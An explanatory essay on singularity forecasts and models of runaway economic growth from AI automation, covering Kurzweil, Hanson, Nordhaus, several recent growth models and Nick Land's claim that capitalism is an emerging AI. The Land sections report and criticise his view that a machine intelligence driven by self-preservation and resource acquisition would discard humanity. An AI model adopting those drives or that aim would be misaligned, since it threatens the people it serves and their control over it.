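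Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on invention instead of population. He argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, which makes each stage quicker than the last. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Improvement in a particular technology, such as the vacuum tube, slows as it approaches its limits, but by then another technology is ready to take over, so the overall trend can continue.

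One of his main graphs plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, comparing how long ago each happened with the time until the next one. When both scales are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from hundreds of millions of years to about a decade. Another graph shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy from about 1900 onwards, through five successive technologies from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. This line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage growth rate has also risen.

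Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from the computing graph. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, and of all human brains together at about 10^26. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it adds 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considers that expansion profound enough to call the singularity. Nothing on the curve changes at that point, however. A year's new machines would match the combined capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, and a forecaster who considered that profound enough could have chosen that date instead.

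Kurzweil's account relies heavily on markets, although it is usually classed as a theory of technology. He considers competition the main force behind the law of accelerating returns, because a company that doesn't improve its products loses its customers. As computing becomes more useful, businesses also invest more in improving it, which he cites as one reason the growth rate keeps rising. Without that investment, his curve would flatten even if every technical advance still made the next one easier.

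Kurzweil expects people ultimately to merge with their machines. Microscopic devices in the brain would connect it to computers outside the body, until most of a person's thinking was no longer biological. The resulting civilisation would eventually spread through the universe and turn suitable matter into computers. He regards the descendants of this merger as human, so his scenario has no rival machine species that leaves humanity behind.

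Kurzweil does not expect a mathematical singularity. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, under which A never reaches infinity, to one that raises A to a power above 1. The equation could hold if progress depended on the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and if that productivity rose with the logarithm of their number because they learned a little from one another. It produces double-exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

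Critics, including the biologist P. Z. Myers, objected that Kurzweil had picked milestones to fit his line. Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which showed much the same trend. He therefore did not invent the pattern, but the other compilers could share a bias. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone who lists one important event from about 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 and so on will get a straight line on Kurzweil's graph whenever they live. A scholar in 1500 who did the same would have found invention speeding up towards 1500.

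The computing graph is much better evidence, because nobody has to judge whether a calculation is important. But it measures the price of hardware, so drawing conclusions about intelligence from it requires a separate argument that enough computing power will produce intelligence.

### Hanson's three economies

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead divides the same long record into periods of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. In his fit, the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. The farming economy therefore grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred during the foraging period and again during the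 farming period.

If a new mode of growth replaces industry after a similar amount of growth, the change could come within this century. A speed-up similar to earlier ones would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. The curve doesn't show what could grow so fast, but Hanson has argued elsewhere that software copies of human minds could.

Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year since the 1870s, through the arrival of the telephone, antibiotics and the internet. A hyperbola can't explain this, because the rate should have climbed throughout. Under Hanson's scheme of steady modes, a century and a half of steady growth is normal and doesn't help predict when the next jump will come.

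Hanson's forecast for the next mode rests on only two jumps, and he said that the record "weakly suggests" it. Two ratios are too few to show how much such ratios vary, and both depend on how the model is fitted to the data. The fitted doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson's model accounts for this by making the change from farming to industry gradual. If the calculation uses the actual pace of about 3 per cent a year, a doubling takes 23 years, and industry is only about 40 times as fast as farming. Another 40-fold jump would give a doubling time of seven months instead of nine days. Either would be extraordinary, but the method is of little help with planning because it doesn't establish which is more likely.

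The definition of a mode is also flexible. Someone who counted the rise of cities, the printing press or the growth of world trade as a transition would find smaller jumps between modes and predict a slower next mode.

### Is the economy accelerating now?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in recent economic data. He reasoned that cheap computing can drive runaway growth only if it can replace other inputs. Otherwise, growth will depend on whatever remains scarce. If computing can replace other inputs, businesses and customers should spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper.

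He turned this into a set of tests, mostly with American figures.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers would spend a rising share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | They did not |
| Productivity growth would accelerate | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of national income would rise | It was rising slowly |
| Information technology's share of all capital would rise | It was rising slowly |
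| The price of capital goods would fall ever faster | No lasting acceleration |
| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | It did not |
| Wages would grow ever faster | They did not |

Even the two favourable trends would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity, and he concluded that one was not near.

The same measures have moved further since. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2024, well above the average for the 2010s but only about the pace of the computer boom between 1995 and 2004. Labour's share of income in American business fell from about 64 per cent at the start of the century to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. At that rate it would take well over a century to reach zero. The fall may also have causes unrelated to automation, such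 as weaker competition that lets companies charge higher prices.

Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting a slow, economy-wide acceleration than a sudden one. If AI sped up research inside one company, national statistics might show little until its products reached the market, and official estimates arrive months later and are revised for years. His results are therefore good evidence that computing had not set off runaway growth by the time he wrote. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could do so later, because the AI of that period could replace few workers.

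### How far a curve can be trusted

The hyperbola, the double exponential and the sequence of modes all describe a past in which growth sped up, but they imply very different futures. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, the double exponential grows ever faster but stays finite, and the sequence of modes has a long steady period followed by a jump. The record is too sparse and uncertain to distinguish between them.

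More data would not settle the matter quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an observer must see to tell constant from accelerating progress, assuming the observer already knows the starting pace and how much acceleration to look for. If AI research has the returns that Chan and colleagues estimate and each improvement is 5 per cent, a test with a 5 per cent error rate needs about 45 improvements. By then the software is nine times as efficient, and almost ten of the roughly 17 months before the model reaches infinity have passed. A historian with a few dozen population estimates, many of them guesses, is in a much worse position.

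The long record does at least show that growth rates can change enormously. The economy once took about a thousand years to double, and later took only a few decades. A sceptic who rules out another such change because growth has been steady since the 1870s is also extrapolating from past growth, but over a shorter period.

The long record of growth can't be used to date a singularity, because the conditions behind a trend may end before the singularity arrives. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on von Foerster is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), points out that someone in 200 BC who extended the growth of the Neolithic period would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. He also calculates that if the whole world's population declined at Japan's current rate, no one would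 be left by 5 May 3108. He takes neither forecast seriously and recommends the same caution with AI, where progress may be fast and important without accelerating forever.

A forecast is easier to check when it comes with a mechanism, because the mechanism identifies the causal step the forecast depends on. Kremer's loop depended on better technology leading to more people. In the 1970s, a demographer could see from birth rates that this step was failing, even though total population was still ahead of the forecast. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers. The number of researchers would then depend on whether an artificial researcher earns more than it costs to run, rather than on how many children people want.

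## How could investment and automation produce runaway growth?

Machines, buildings and software are all products of the economy, so a society that saves part of its output can have more of them next year. The number of workers, however, depends on how many children people had decades ago. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, investment would increase the supply of labor too. That could restart Kremer's loop, which broke when richer families started having fewer children.

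### Why more machines are not enough

Economists usually describe output with an equation like this:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Y is annual output, K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, traditionally about one third. If K and L both double, so does output. If only K doubles, output is multiplied by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent. A bakery with twice as many ovens and the same number of bakers sells more bread, but not twice as much.

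Wear and tear, however, rises in proportion to capital. Suppose a country saves 25 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Once its capital is worth five years' output, all its savings go towards replacing worn-out capital. Growth then stops unless technology improves or the workforce expands.

If machines can do all the work, labour is no longer scarce. Twice as many machines, including the ones that operate the others, produce twice as much, so Y = BK, where B is the yearly output from each unit of capital. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate δ, the growth rate is

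growth rate = sB − δ

If capital is worth three years' output, B is one third. With the other numbers unchanged, the economy saves the equivalent of 8.3 per cent of its capital each year, loses 5 per cent to wear and tear, and grows by 3.3 per cent. It doubles every 21 years and can keep growing indefinitely, even without new inventions or any workers. But the world economy already grows at close to 3.3 per cent a year.

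Saving more would raise the growth rate. An economy that reinvested half its output would grow by 11.7 per cent a year, and one that reinvested everything would grow by 28 per cent. Each rate would still be constant over time, which corresponds to p = 1 in the growth equation. Full automation by itself therefore produces exponential growth, which can be quite slow. Growth would be zero if the machines that replaced people were so expensive that B fell to 0.2, although firms would presumably keep hiring people in that case.

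Growth runs away only if B rises. If inventors improved machines by 1 per cent a year regardless of what happened in the rest of the economy, B would double in 70 years and growth would climb from 3.3 to 11.7 per cent. Growth would keep climbing, but output would be finite at every date. For output to become infinite by some date, B must rise with the size of the economy. In the model, this happens after about 183 years if every doubling of capital raises B by 7 per cent, and after 37 years if it raises B by 41 per cent.

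Productivity could rise with output because a larger economy can fund more research. Doubling the number of factories doubles output if their designs stay the same, but research can also improve the designs that all the factories use. An economy that doubles both its factories and its laboratories therefore more than doubles its output, as long as new designs don't become too hard to find.

### How much work would machines have to take over?

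Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions for runaway growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They distinguished a mild explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, from one in which output reaches infinity at a definite date. The mild kind occurs if machines make all the goods while human researchers keep improving technology at a steady pace. The second kind becomes possible if machines also do the research.

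Machines don't have to do everything for this to happen, provided that no task is a strict bottleneck. Let m be the share of research effort that comes from capital, and let r again be the returns to research effort. A 1 per cent rise in capital raises research effort by m per cent and eventually raises technology by mr per cent. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new capital, and this raises output again, so the total effect on capital is mr/(1−α) per cent. The loop feeds itself if this is more than the original 1 per cent, which means

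mr > 1 − α

The right-hand side is labour's share of income from production. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set r at only one third. With r that low, automating all research would not be enough to cause runaway growth in the whole economy. Labour's share would also have to fall below one third, and in American business it is still more than half.

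An average for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore built a model in which progress in one field of research also helps the others (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, which makes AI labour more plentiful. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

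In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their own work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that growth explodes if AI takes over just 13 per cent of workers' tasks in every sector, including research.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. The amount of AI labour depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how good the chips are, and how efficiently software uses them. If labour of all kinds increases by 1 per cent and the economy has time to adjust, AI labour rises through four channels, given rough but plausible returns.

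| Effect of 1 per cent more labour everywhere | Rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| More output, some of which buys chips | 1 per cent |
| Better general technology, which raises output further | 0.5 per cent |
| Better chips | 5 per cent |
| More efficient AI software | 1 per cent |
| Total | 7.5 per cent |

If AI does a fraction f of workers' tasks, 1 per cent more AI labour counts as f per cent more labour overall, which then raises AI labour by a further 7.5f per cent. This further rise is larger than the original 1 per cent if f is above 1/7.5, or about 13 per cent.

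Most of the total comes from chips. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Progress did get harder, as Thorstad argued, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of capacity, a return that hardly any other field has matched. Automating hardware research therefore matters far more than automating the same fraction of other work. The summary by Davidson and colleagues gives a ratio of about ten when the other work is making final goods. Their working paper gives about five for that comparison and ten for the comparison with general research, as the table also implies. These estimates depend on Moore's law, however, and chip designers may not get such high returns as transistors approach the size of atoms.

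Growth also responds more strongly as automation approaches the threshold. If each gain in AI labour produces another gain half as large, the total is twice the first gain, but if each produces another nine-tenths as large, the total is ten times the first. In the full model, automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 per cent is enough to make growth explode.

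Davidson and colleagues also simulated a less even pattern of automation, in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output reached infinity within six years. In the simplified calculation, software research contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, and 5 per cent of the remaining 6.5 adds about 0.3, so the small amount of automation elsewhere lifts the total above the threshold. But if the returns to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be just over 0.9 and there would be no explosion. Values that low are well within the range of current estimates. If the total is only slightly more than 1, an explosion can still take many decades.

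Neither the 13 per cent threshold nor the six-year simulation allows for bottlenecks. Both calculations assume that each doubling of the work done on automated tasks raises output by the same percentage, however plentiful that work has become. On this assumption, a hospital could treat any number of patients with the same number of nurses if it had enough AI to do its paperwork. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how close the real economy is to an explosion.

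### The tasks that hold everything back

Jones and Tonetti assume the opposite. In their model, every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at work that accounts for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

As before, σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The table shows the gains for software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy, and for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at one third.

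| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 0.9 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 6 per cent | 238 per cent |
| 1 (no task is essential) | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The 19 per cent gain looks absurdly small for infinite intelligence, partly because the example leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 per cent. Once investment had caught up, output would be about 2.7 times its old level, a very large but finite increase.

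Computers have behaved much as this model predicts. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently, because the price of computing fell so far as it became abundant. The same pattern made Nordhaus doubt that a singularity was near.

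Jones and Tonetti attribute past growth to automation, which moved one task after another from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains almost nothing at first. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have, which makes a machine about twice as productive relative to a worker after twenty years. If firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, they would have missed at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

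To project this forward, Jones and Tonetti assume that output funds research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They ran the model with machines improving at the pace of business as a whole, and again with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
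| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2 per cent a year | 4.2 per cent a year |
| Growth later | 2.5 per cent in 2075 | Nearly 10 per cent in 2040 |
| Infinity, if machines can eventually do every task | Not this century | Before 2060 |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines improve at the same rate as in business as a whole, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for about 75 years, but strongly affects growth after that. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year.

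The measurements behind these projections are fragile. To measure how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge each one. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in business as a whole shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The faster projection has another weakness, because it starts with growth at twice the economy's actual rate.

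These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026, and other versions differ. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses an earlier draft in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040. In the fastest case of a later version, described in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

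### Can automation outrun the drag?

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. As AI workers become more plentiful in the tasks they can do, each additional one adds less, which weakens the feedback loop. But each newly automated task gives AI workers more useful work to do, so growth can still explode if AI learns new tasks quickly enough to offset its falling value in the old ones. Tadepalli's second condition, that the human share of AI research must shrink fast enough, applies the same reasoning to a single industry.

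Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines improve fast enough. Their approximate formula puts the threshold at automating about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate that American business has been automating 1.7 per cent, but the data aren't good enough to show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. The computer industry has been automating about 4 per cent.

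AI could move much faster than either. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon, which takes about four months, automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work in AI research. If anything like this pace spread to the rest of the economy, Jones and Tonetti's slow projection would be irrelevant. But Tadepalli's estimate comes from tests of software and research tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's examples of weak links include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Trends in software tests don't show when machines will do these jobs well, or whether customers will accept machines doing them.

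The order in which AI becomes able to do tasks also affects when the benefits appear. The largest gains come at the end, when the last few bottlenecks disappear. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links might slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the dangers. Almost everything must work for an economy to prosper, but an attacker has to break only one essential part of it, such as the financial system.

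### When data is what accumulates

Investment could also lead to runaway growth without deliberate research. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims records how each claim was handled, and it can train its next system on those records. The better system handles more claims and creates more data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy around this loop, with data taking the place of the researchers in the other models.

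Each task in the model needs its own data, but data from one task can help with another. Experience with insurance claims might help an AI system learn to assess loan applications. If chains of such connections link all the tasks in the economy, machines eventually take over almost all of them. At first, a core of closely connected industries may automate rapidly and generate data that is mainly useful to those same industries, while the rest of the economy still depends on people.

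If the stock of capital is fixed, the last stages of automation are slow, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, a share that fell in inverse proportion to time would drop from 10 per cent after 10 years to 5 per cent after 20, but would take a century to reach 1 per cent. People still do some tasks that machines could do, because the available machines are more useful elsewhere.

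When the economy can invest in more machines, output instead reaches infinity in finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones, and unlike machines, it doesn't wear out. Wages still stagnate in the long run.

Farboodi and colleagues show that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, but their result depends heavily on data being permanent, and real data goes out of date. For example, records of how accountants applied last decade's tax law are of limited use after the law changes, and training on them could make a system worse. The theorem also doesn't specify when an explosion would happen, so it could be centuries away.

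Markets would probably not collect data in the most useful way, because companies choose what to produce without considering how the resulting data would help everyone else. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a planner would start by moving more machines into the tasks with the least data, since those are the future bottlenecks. The profit motive can therefore drive the loop, but not as fast as possible.

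### Ordinary work or AI research?

The economists' models allow two paths to rapid growth. AI might first transform research and then everything else, or it might spread through ordinary jobs, with research as just one of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave a confident version of the research-first view in 2024. He accepted that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. But he wrote that once AI can automate AI research, "that's enough", because the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems themselves. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this claim.

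Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the market-driven path in an essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Research accounts for a small part of the economy's work, and much of past growth came from giving workers more equipment, not from deliberate research. They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks, because scientists don't only reason about abstract problems but also handle equipment, manage people, keep track of long projects and notice when something has gone wrong. An AI system that could do all this could also do many other jobs, so they expected AI to transform much of the economy before it could fully replace researchers. Both later helped found a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they now have a commercial interest in being right.

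The arithmetic partly supports Erdil and Barnett. With returns of one third, even fully automated research can't produce runaway growth in the whole economy while people still do most of the production. Whatever research achieves, people benefit mainly from goods and services, which workers or machines have to produce.

But an average over all research understates what AI companies could achieve, because returns in software and especially in chips are several times higher. These fields also employ very few people, so replacing a tenth of their researchers takes far fewer AI workers than replacing a tenth of all other workers. By August 2026, AI had taken over a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. That figure doesn't measure how much other work has been automated, but it suggests that research need not be automated last.

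Erdil and Barnett could be right that ordinary work will account for most of AI's value, and Aschenbrenner could also be right that research will determine when most of that value arrives. They disagree more deeply about whether automated researchers could solve practical problems, such as those in robotics and medicine, by thinking and running simulations, or would have to wait for experience from the wider economy. If automated researchers needed that experience, research could not get far ahead of broad automation.

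### Robots that build robots

If AI could do only cognitive work, the physical economy would still depend on human labor. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described how this could change in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI would tell each human worker what to do and catch mistakes as they happened. Then robots would take over the physical work, including mining, construction and the manufacture of more robots. They thought such an industrial system might initially be able to reproduce itself in about a year, and faster as the technology improved. They expected that much smaller machines might eventually reproduce faster still, as many living things do.

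The formula sB − δ suggests that an industry that reinvested everything it made, with today's output from each unit of capital, would double in about two and a half years. To double in one year, it would need a little over twice today's productivity, or about nine times if it reinvested just 25 per cent, as in the earlier example. The speed of an industrial explosion therefore depends as much on how much the owners reinvest as on how productive the robots are. Private owners might reinvest nearly everything for a while if they expected enormous profits, and so might a government that feared a rival.

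The formula assumes that robots can do every job in the chain and cost no more than the workers and equipment they replace. A robot factory that still needed people to maintain its machines could grow no faster than its supply of mechanics. Each round also takes much longer than a software improvement, because a new chip factory takes years to build and depends on specialised suppliers who would also have to expand.

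A slower loop may still be more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough probabilities that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own once AI has automated the work involved.

| Loop | What AI improves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The efficiency of AI programs | About 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | About 65 per cent |
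| Chip production | The number of chips | About 80 per cent |

This order is based on judgement rather than measurement, but there is a good reason for it. Better software requires new ideas, and progress slows if those become hard to find too quickly. More chips can come from copying existing factories. Copying alone is enough for exponential growth, and any improvement in the factories then raises the growth rate.

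Copies need materials, energy and land, however, and these can become the scarce input that labour used to be. If natural resources account for 5 per cent of production and their supply is fixed, doubling everything else raises output by 93 per cent instead of 100. Growth would gradually slow unless each doubling also raised productivity by more than 3.5 per cent. Past industries have often done better than that by finding new deposits, using materials more efficiently or switching to substitutes. If resources can't be replaced so easily, they could limit growth even in an economy where machines do all the work.

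## Why do some writers say capitalism itself is the intelligence that takes off?

The British philosopher Nick Land argues that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence in the making, which currently depends on people but will eventually do without them. In the economists' models, capital grows because people save and invest, usually because they want the income. Land thinks this gets the relationship backwards. He taught at the University of Warwick until 1998 and led its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with computing, science fiction and rave music. His writing from those years often reads more like a horror novel than a journal article, but its argument can be stated plainly and tested. His 1994 talk *Meltdown* describes a "technocapital singularity" that began when Renaissance calculation and ocean navigation combined with the spread of trade. Since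 then, he claims, markets have been learning to "manufacture intelligence".

### Feedback without a thermostat

Part of the argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat uses negative feedback: it turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, so the temperature stays about the same. Positive feedback pushes a system further from where it started. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, each sound comes back louder until the speaker howls. Engineers usually treat positive feedback as a fault because it soon reaches a limit or wrecks the equipment.

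Land thought earlier writers had overlooked an important case, the runaway process that redesigns itself as it grows. His 1992 essay "Circuitries", collected in *Fanged Noumena*, calls these processes long-range and separates them from short-range ones, which burn themselves out. For example, a howling loudspeaker only gets louder, while an industry that puts its profits into research ends up with new machines and new limits.

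The other part comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they argued that earlier societies tied production to custom, family and rank, while capitalism loosens these ties by putting a price on everything. For example, a stranger can buy a field that once could pass only from father to son. They called this loosening "deterritorialization", but thought capitalism also keeps creating new ties, such as those of the nation and the modern family. In a passage that accelerationists often quote, they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further into it and "accelerate the process". Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), equates deterritorialization with positive feedback and writes that accelerationism has never really been about anything else.

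Deleuze and Guattari would probably not have accepted this use of their work. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, notes that they later warned that deterritorialization could do harm, and that Land dismissed the warning. They had also denied that the rules governing capital amount to a cybernetic machine. Land quotes this denial in "Circuitries" and rejects it as humanism. The claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence is therefore Land's own.

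### How a market might learn

Suppose many firms try different ways of making the same thing. Those whose methods earn more than they cost can expand, others copy them, and the rest shrink or close. Nobody has to plan a method or know why it works. The market as a whole still finds and keeps the better methods, much as natural selection finds and keeps a better wing.

Some of the improvements also make selection better. Double-entry bookkeeping helped merchants see which ventures were profitable, the telegraph let them compare distant prices, and computers let a company test thousands of designs before building one. Greater productive power thus makes selection quicker or more accurate, which further increases productive power. Land writes that "commercialization and industrialization mutually excite each other".

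Land's 2014 essay "Teleoplexy" explains how this process could acquire an aim of its own. He starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a roundabout way of producing things. For example, a fisherman who stops fishing for a week to make a net will catch more fish later. The net is a means to the end of getting fish. But if fishermen compete, those who spend more of their gains on nets, and then on machines for making nets, will outgrow those who spend more on food, so production increasingly serves to expand production.

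This effect can be strong. Two owners start with equal amounts of capital, which earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half the income. After 50 years the first has about ten times as much as the second, or 91 per cent of their combined capital. Most of the capital ends up with the owner who behaves as if growth were the only goal, even if neither values growth for its own sake. *Meltdown* similarly argues that investors in general can profit from the process only by following its rule of maximising profit.

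The strangest version of the claim comes from Land's 1993 essay "Machinic Desire". In a sentence quoted in The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. The New World takes this as a belief that causes can run backwards in time. A less mystical reading is possible, because investors pay for machines today based on what they expect those machines to earn later. They can therefore help create the future they imagine by funding it. If they are wrong, they can also fund a bubble.

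### What becomes of people

In Land's account, the process ends in a planetary machine intelligence with no place for humanity. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes in the *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction*. *Meltdown* calls people "drag", since firms have a reason to replace workers who cost more than machines, and predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Markets drive the process throughout, but they benefit workers and customers only early on, as a side effect.

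"Machinic Desire" draws on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On his account, organic molecules grew on the crystals, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed them. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines might now be replacing people in the same way, and Land agreed. The comparison shows that a process can discard what it started from, but it gives no reason to think that machines will discard people.

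Good's intelligence explosion starts with one machine that somebody builds, so controlling the machine would control the explosion. Land describes one that has been under way for about five centuries, is spread across the whole of society, and has no designer. In his account, an AI laboratory is a late part of the process rather than its origin, and a company couldn't stop the explosion by holding its machine back, because it would lose business to one that didn't.

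Land also disagrees with Bostrom about goals. Bostrom treats resources and security as means to whatever final goal a system has. According to The New World, Land thinks the drives that matter are self-preservation, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. His argument about competition supports this view, since a system that diverted resources to other goals would fall behind one that reinvested everything. But this holds only while the competition lasts. A singleton, the unchallenged world power that Bostrom described, could stop expanding and use its resources for another goal, such as writing poetry or making paperclips.

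### Is selection for profit a kind of intelligence?

In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, a critic's account of Land's philosophy, The Dangerous Maybe interprets the claim that capitalism is AI to mean that capitalism is the process through which artificial superintelligence comes into existence. This could be true even if markets themselves weren't intelligent, just as evolution produced people without being intelligent.

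The stronger claim, that the market already thinks, depends on a very broad definition of thinking. Markets produce solutions that no participant could have found alone, but they do it through selection, which weeds out failures only after they happen. A mind can imagine failures in advance, and Vinge draws a similar contrast between humans and animals. People within firms, and increasingly AI systems, do this kind of imagining, but the market as a whole has no model of possible futures to compare.

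Alex Williams, a left-wing accelerationist writing in the journal e-flux, objects that Land erases the difference between thought and everything else. If every process in nature is already a kind of thinking, calling capital intelligent adds little. It is also hard to say why anyone should believe Land's theory if reasons and evidence are only further forces acting on people. This is a serious objection to Land's philosophy, but it doesn't refute the economic argument, because a process can be dangerous by being good at finding ways to make money, whether or not it thinks.

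The economic argument has a different weakness. Markets select for profit, not productive power. A company can also raise its profits by buying a rival, lobbying for a tariff or dumping its waste in a river. If these pay better than invention, selection favours them. Competition, law and taxes affect which methods pay, so how well the market "learns" depends partly on institutions outside it.

Positive feedback also doesn't guarantee runaway growth. As with Good's machines, each round could bring a smaller gain than the last, and Land offers no measurements to rule this out.

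*Meltdown* gives a timetable, with thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to 1, as in the p = 2 case. The remaining gaps add up to one more year, which puts the infinity in 2012. Eight of the ten dates fall in the long period of steady growth in American output per person. Land may have had in mind a change in culture or technology that output doesn't capture, but he doesn't say what happened at each threshold, so nobody can check. He seems to have chosen the dates to fit the pattern.

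Williams also reports an objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Nature is continuous, but computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements. In complex systems such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until the prediction is useless. Negarestani concludes that a process built on computation can't produce the unstoppable acceleration Land describes. His argument shows that machines can't predict everything, but a firm only has to predict slightly better than its rivals.

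### Who sets the direction?

Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that people make every technology for human purposes, and that talk of an inevitable Singularity hides those purposes. Davis uses "Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense of a merger of people and machines. The idea promises believers an escape from death, though Davis notes that its promoters rarely mention who would be allowed to live forever. Davis regards it as a corporate ideology that gives companies an authority over social life that voters cannot hold to account.

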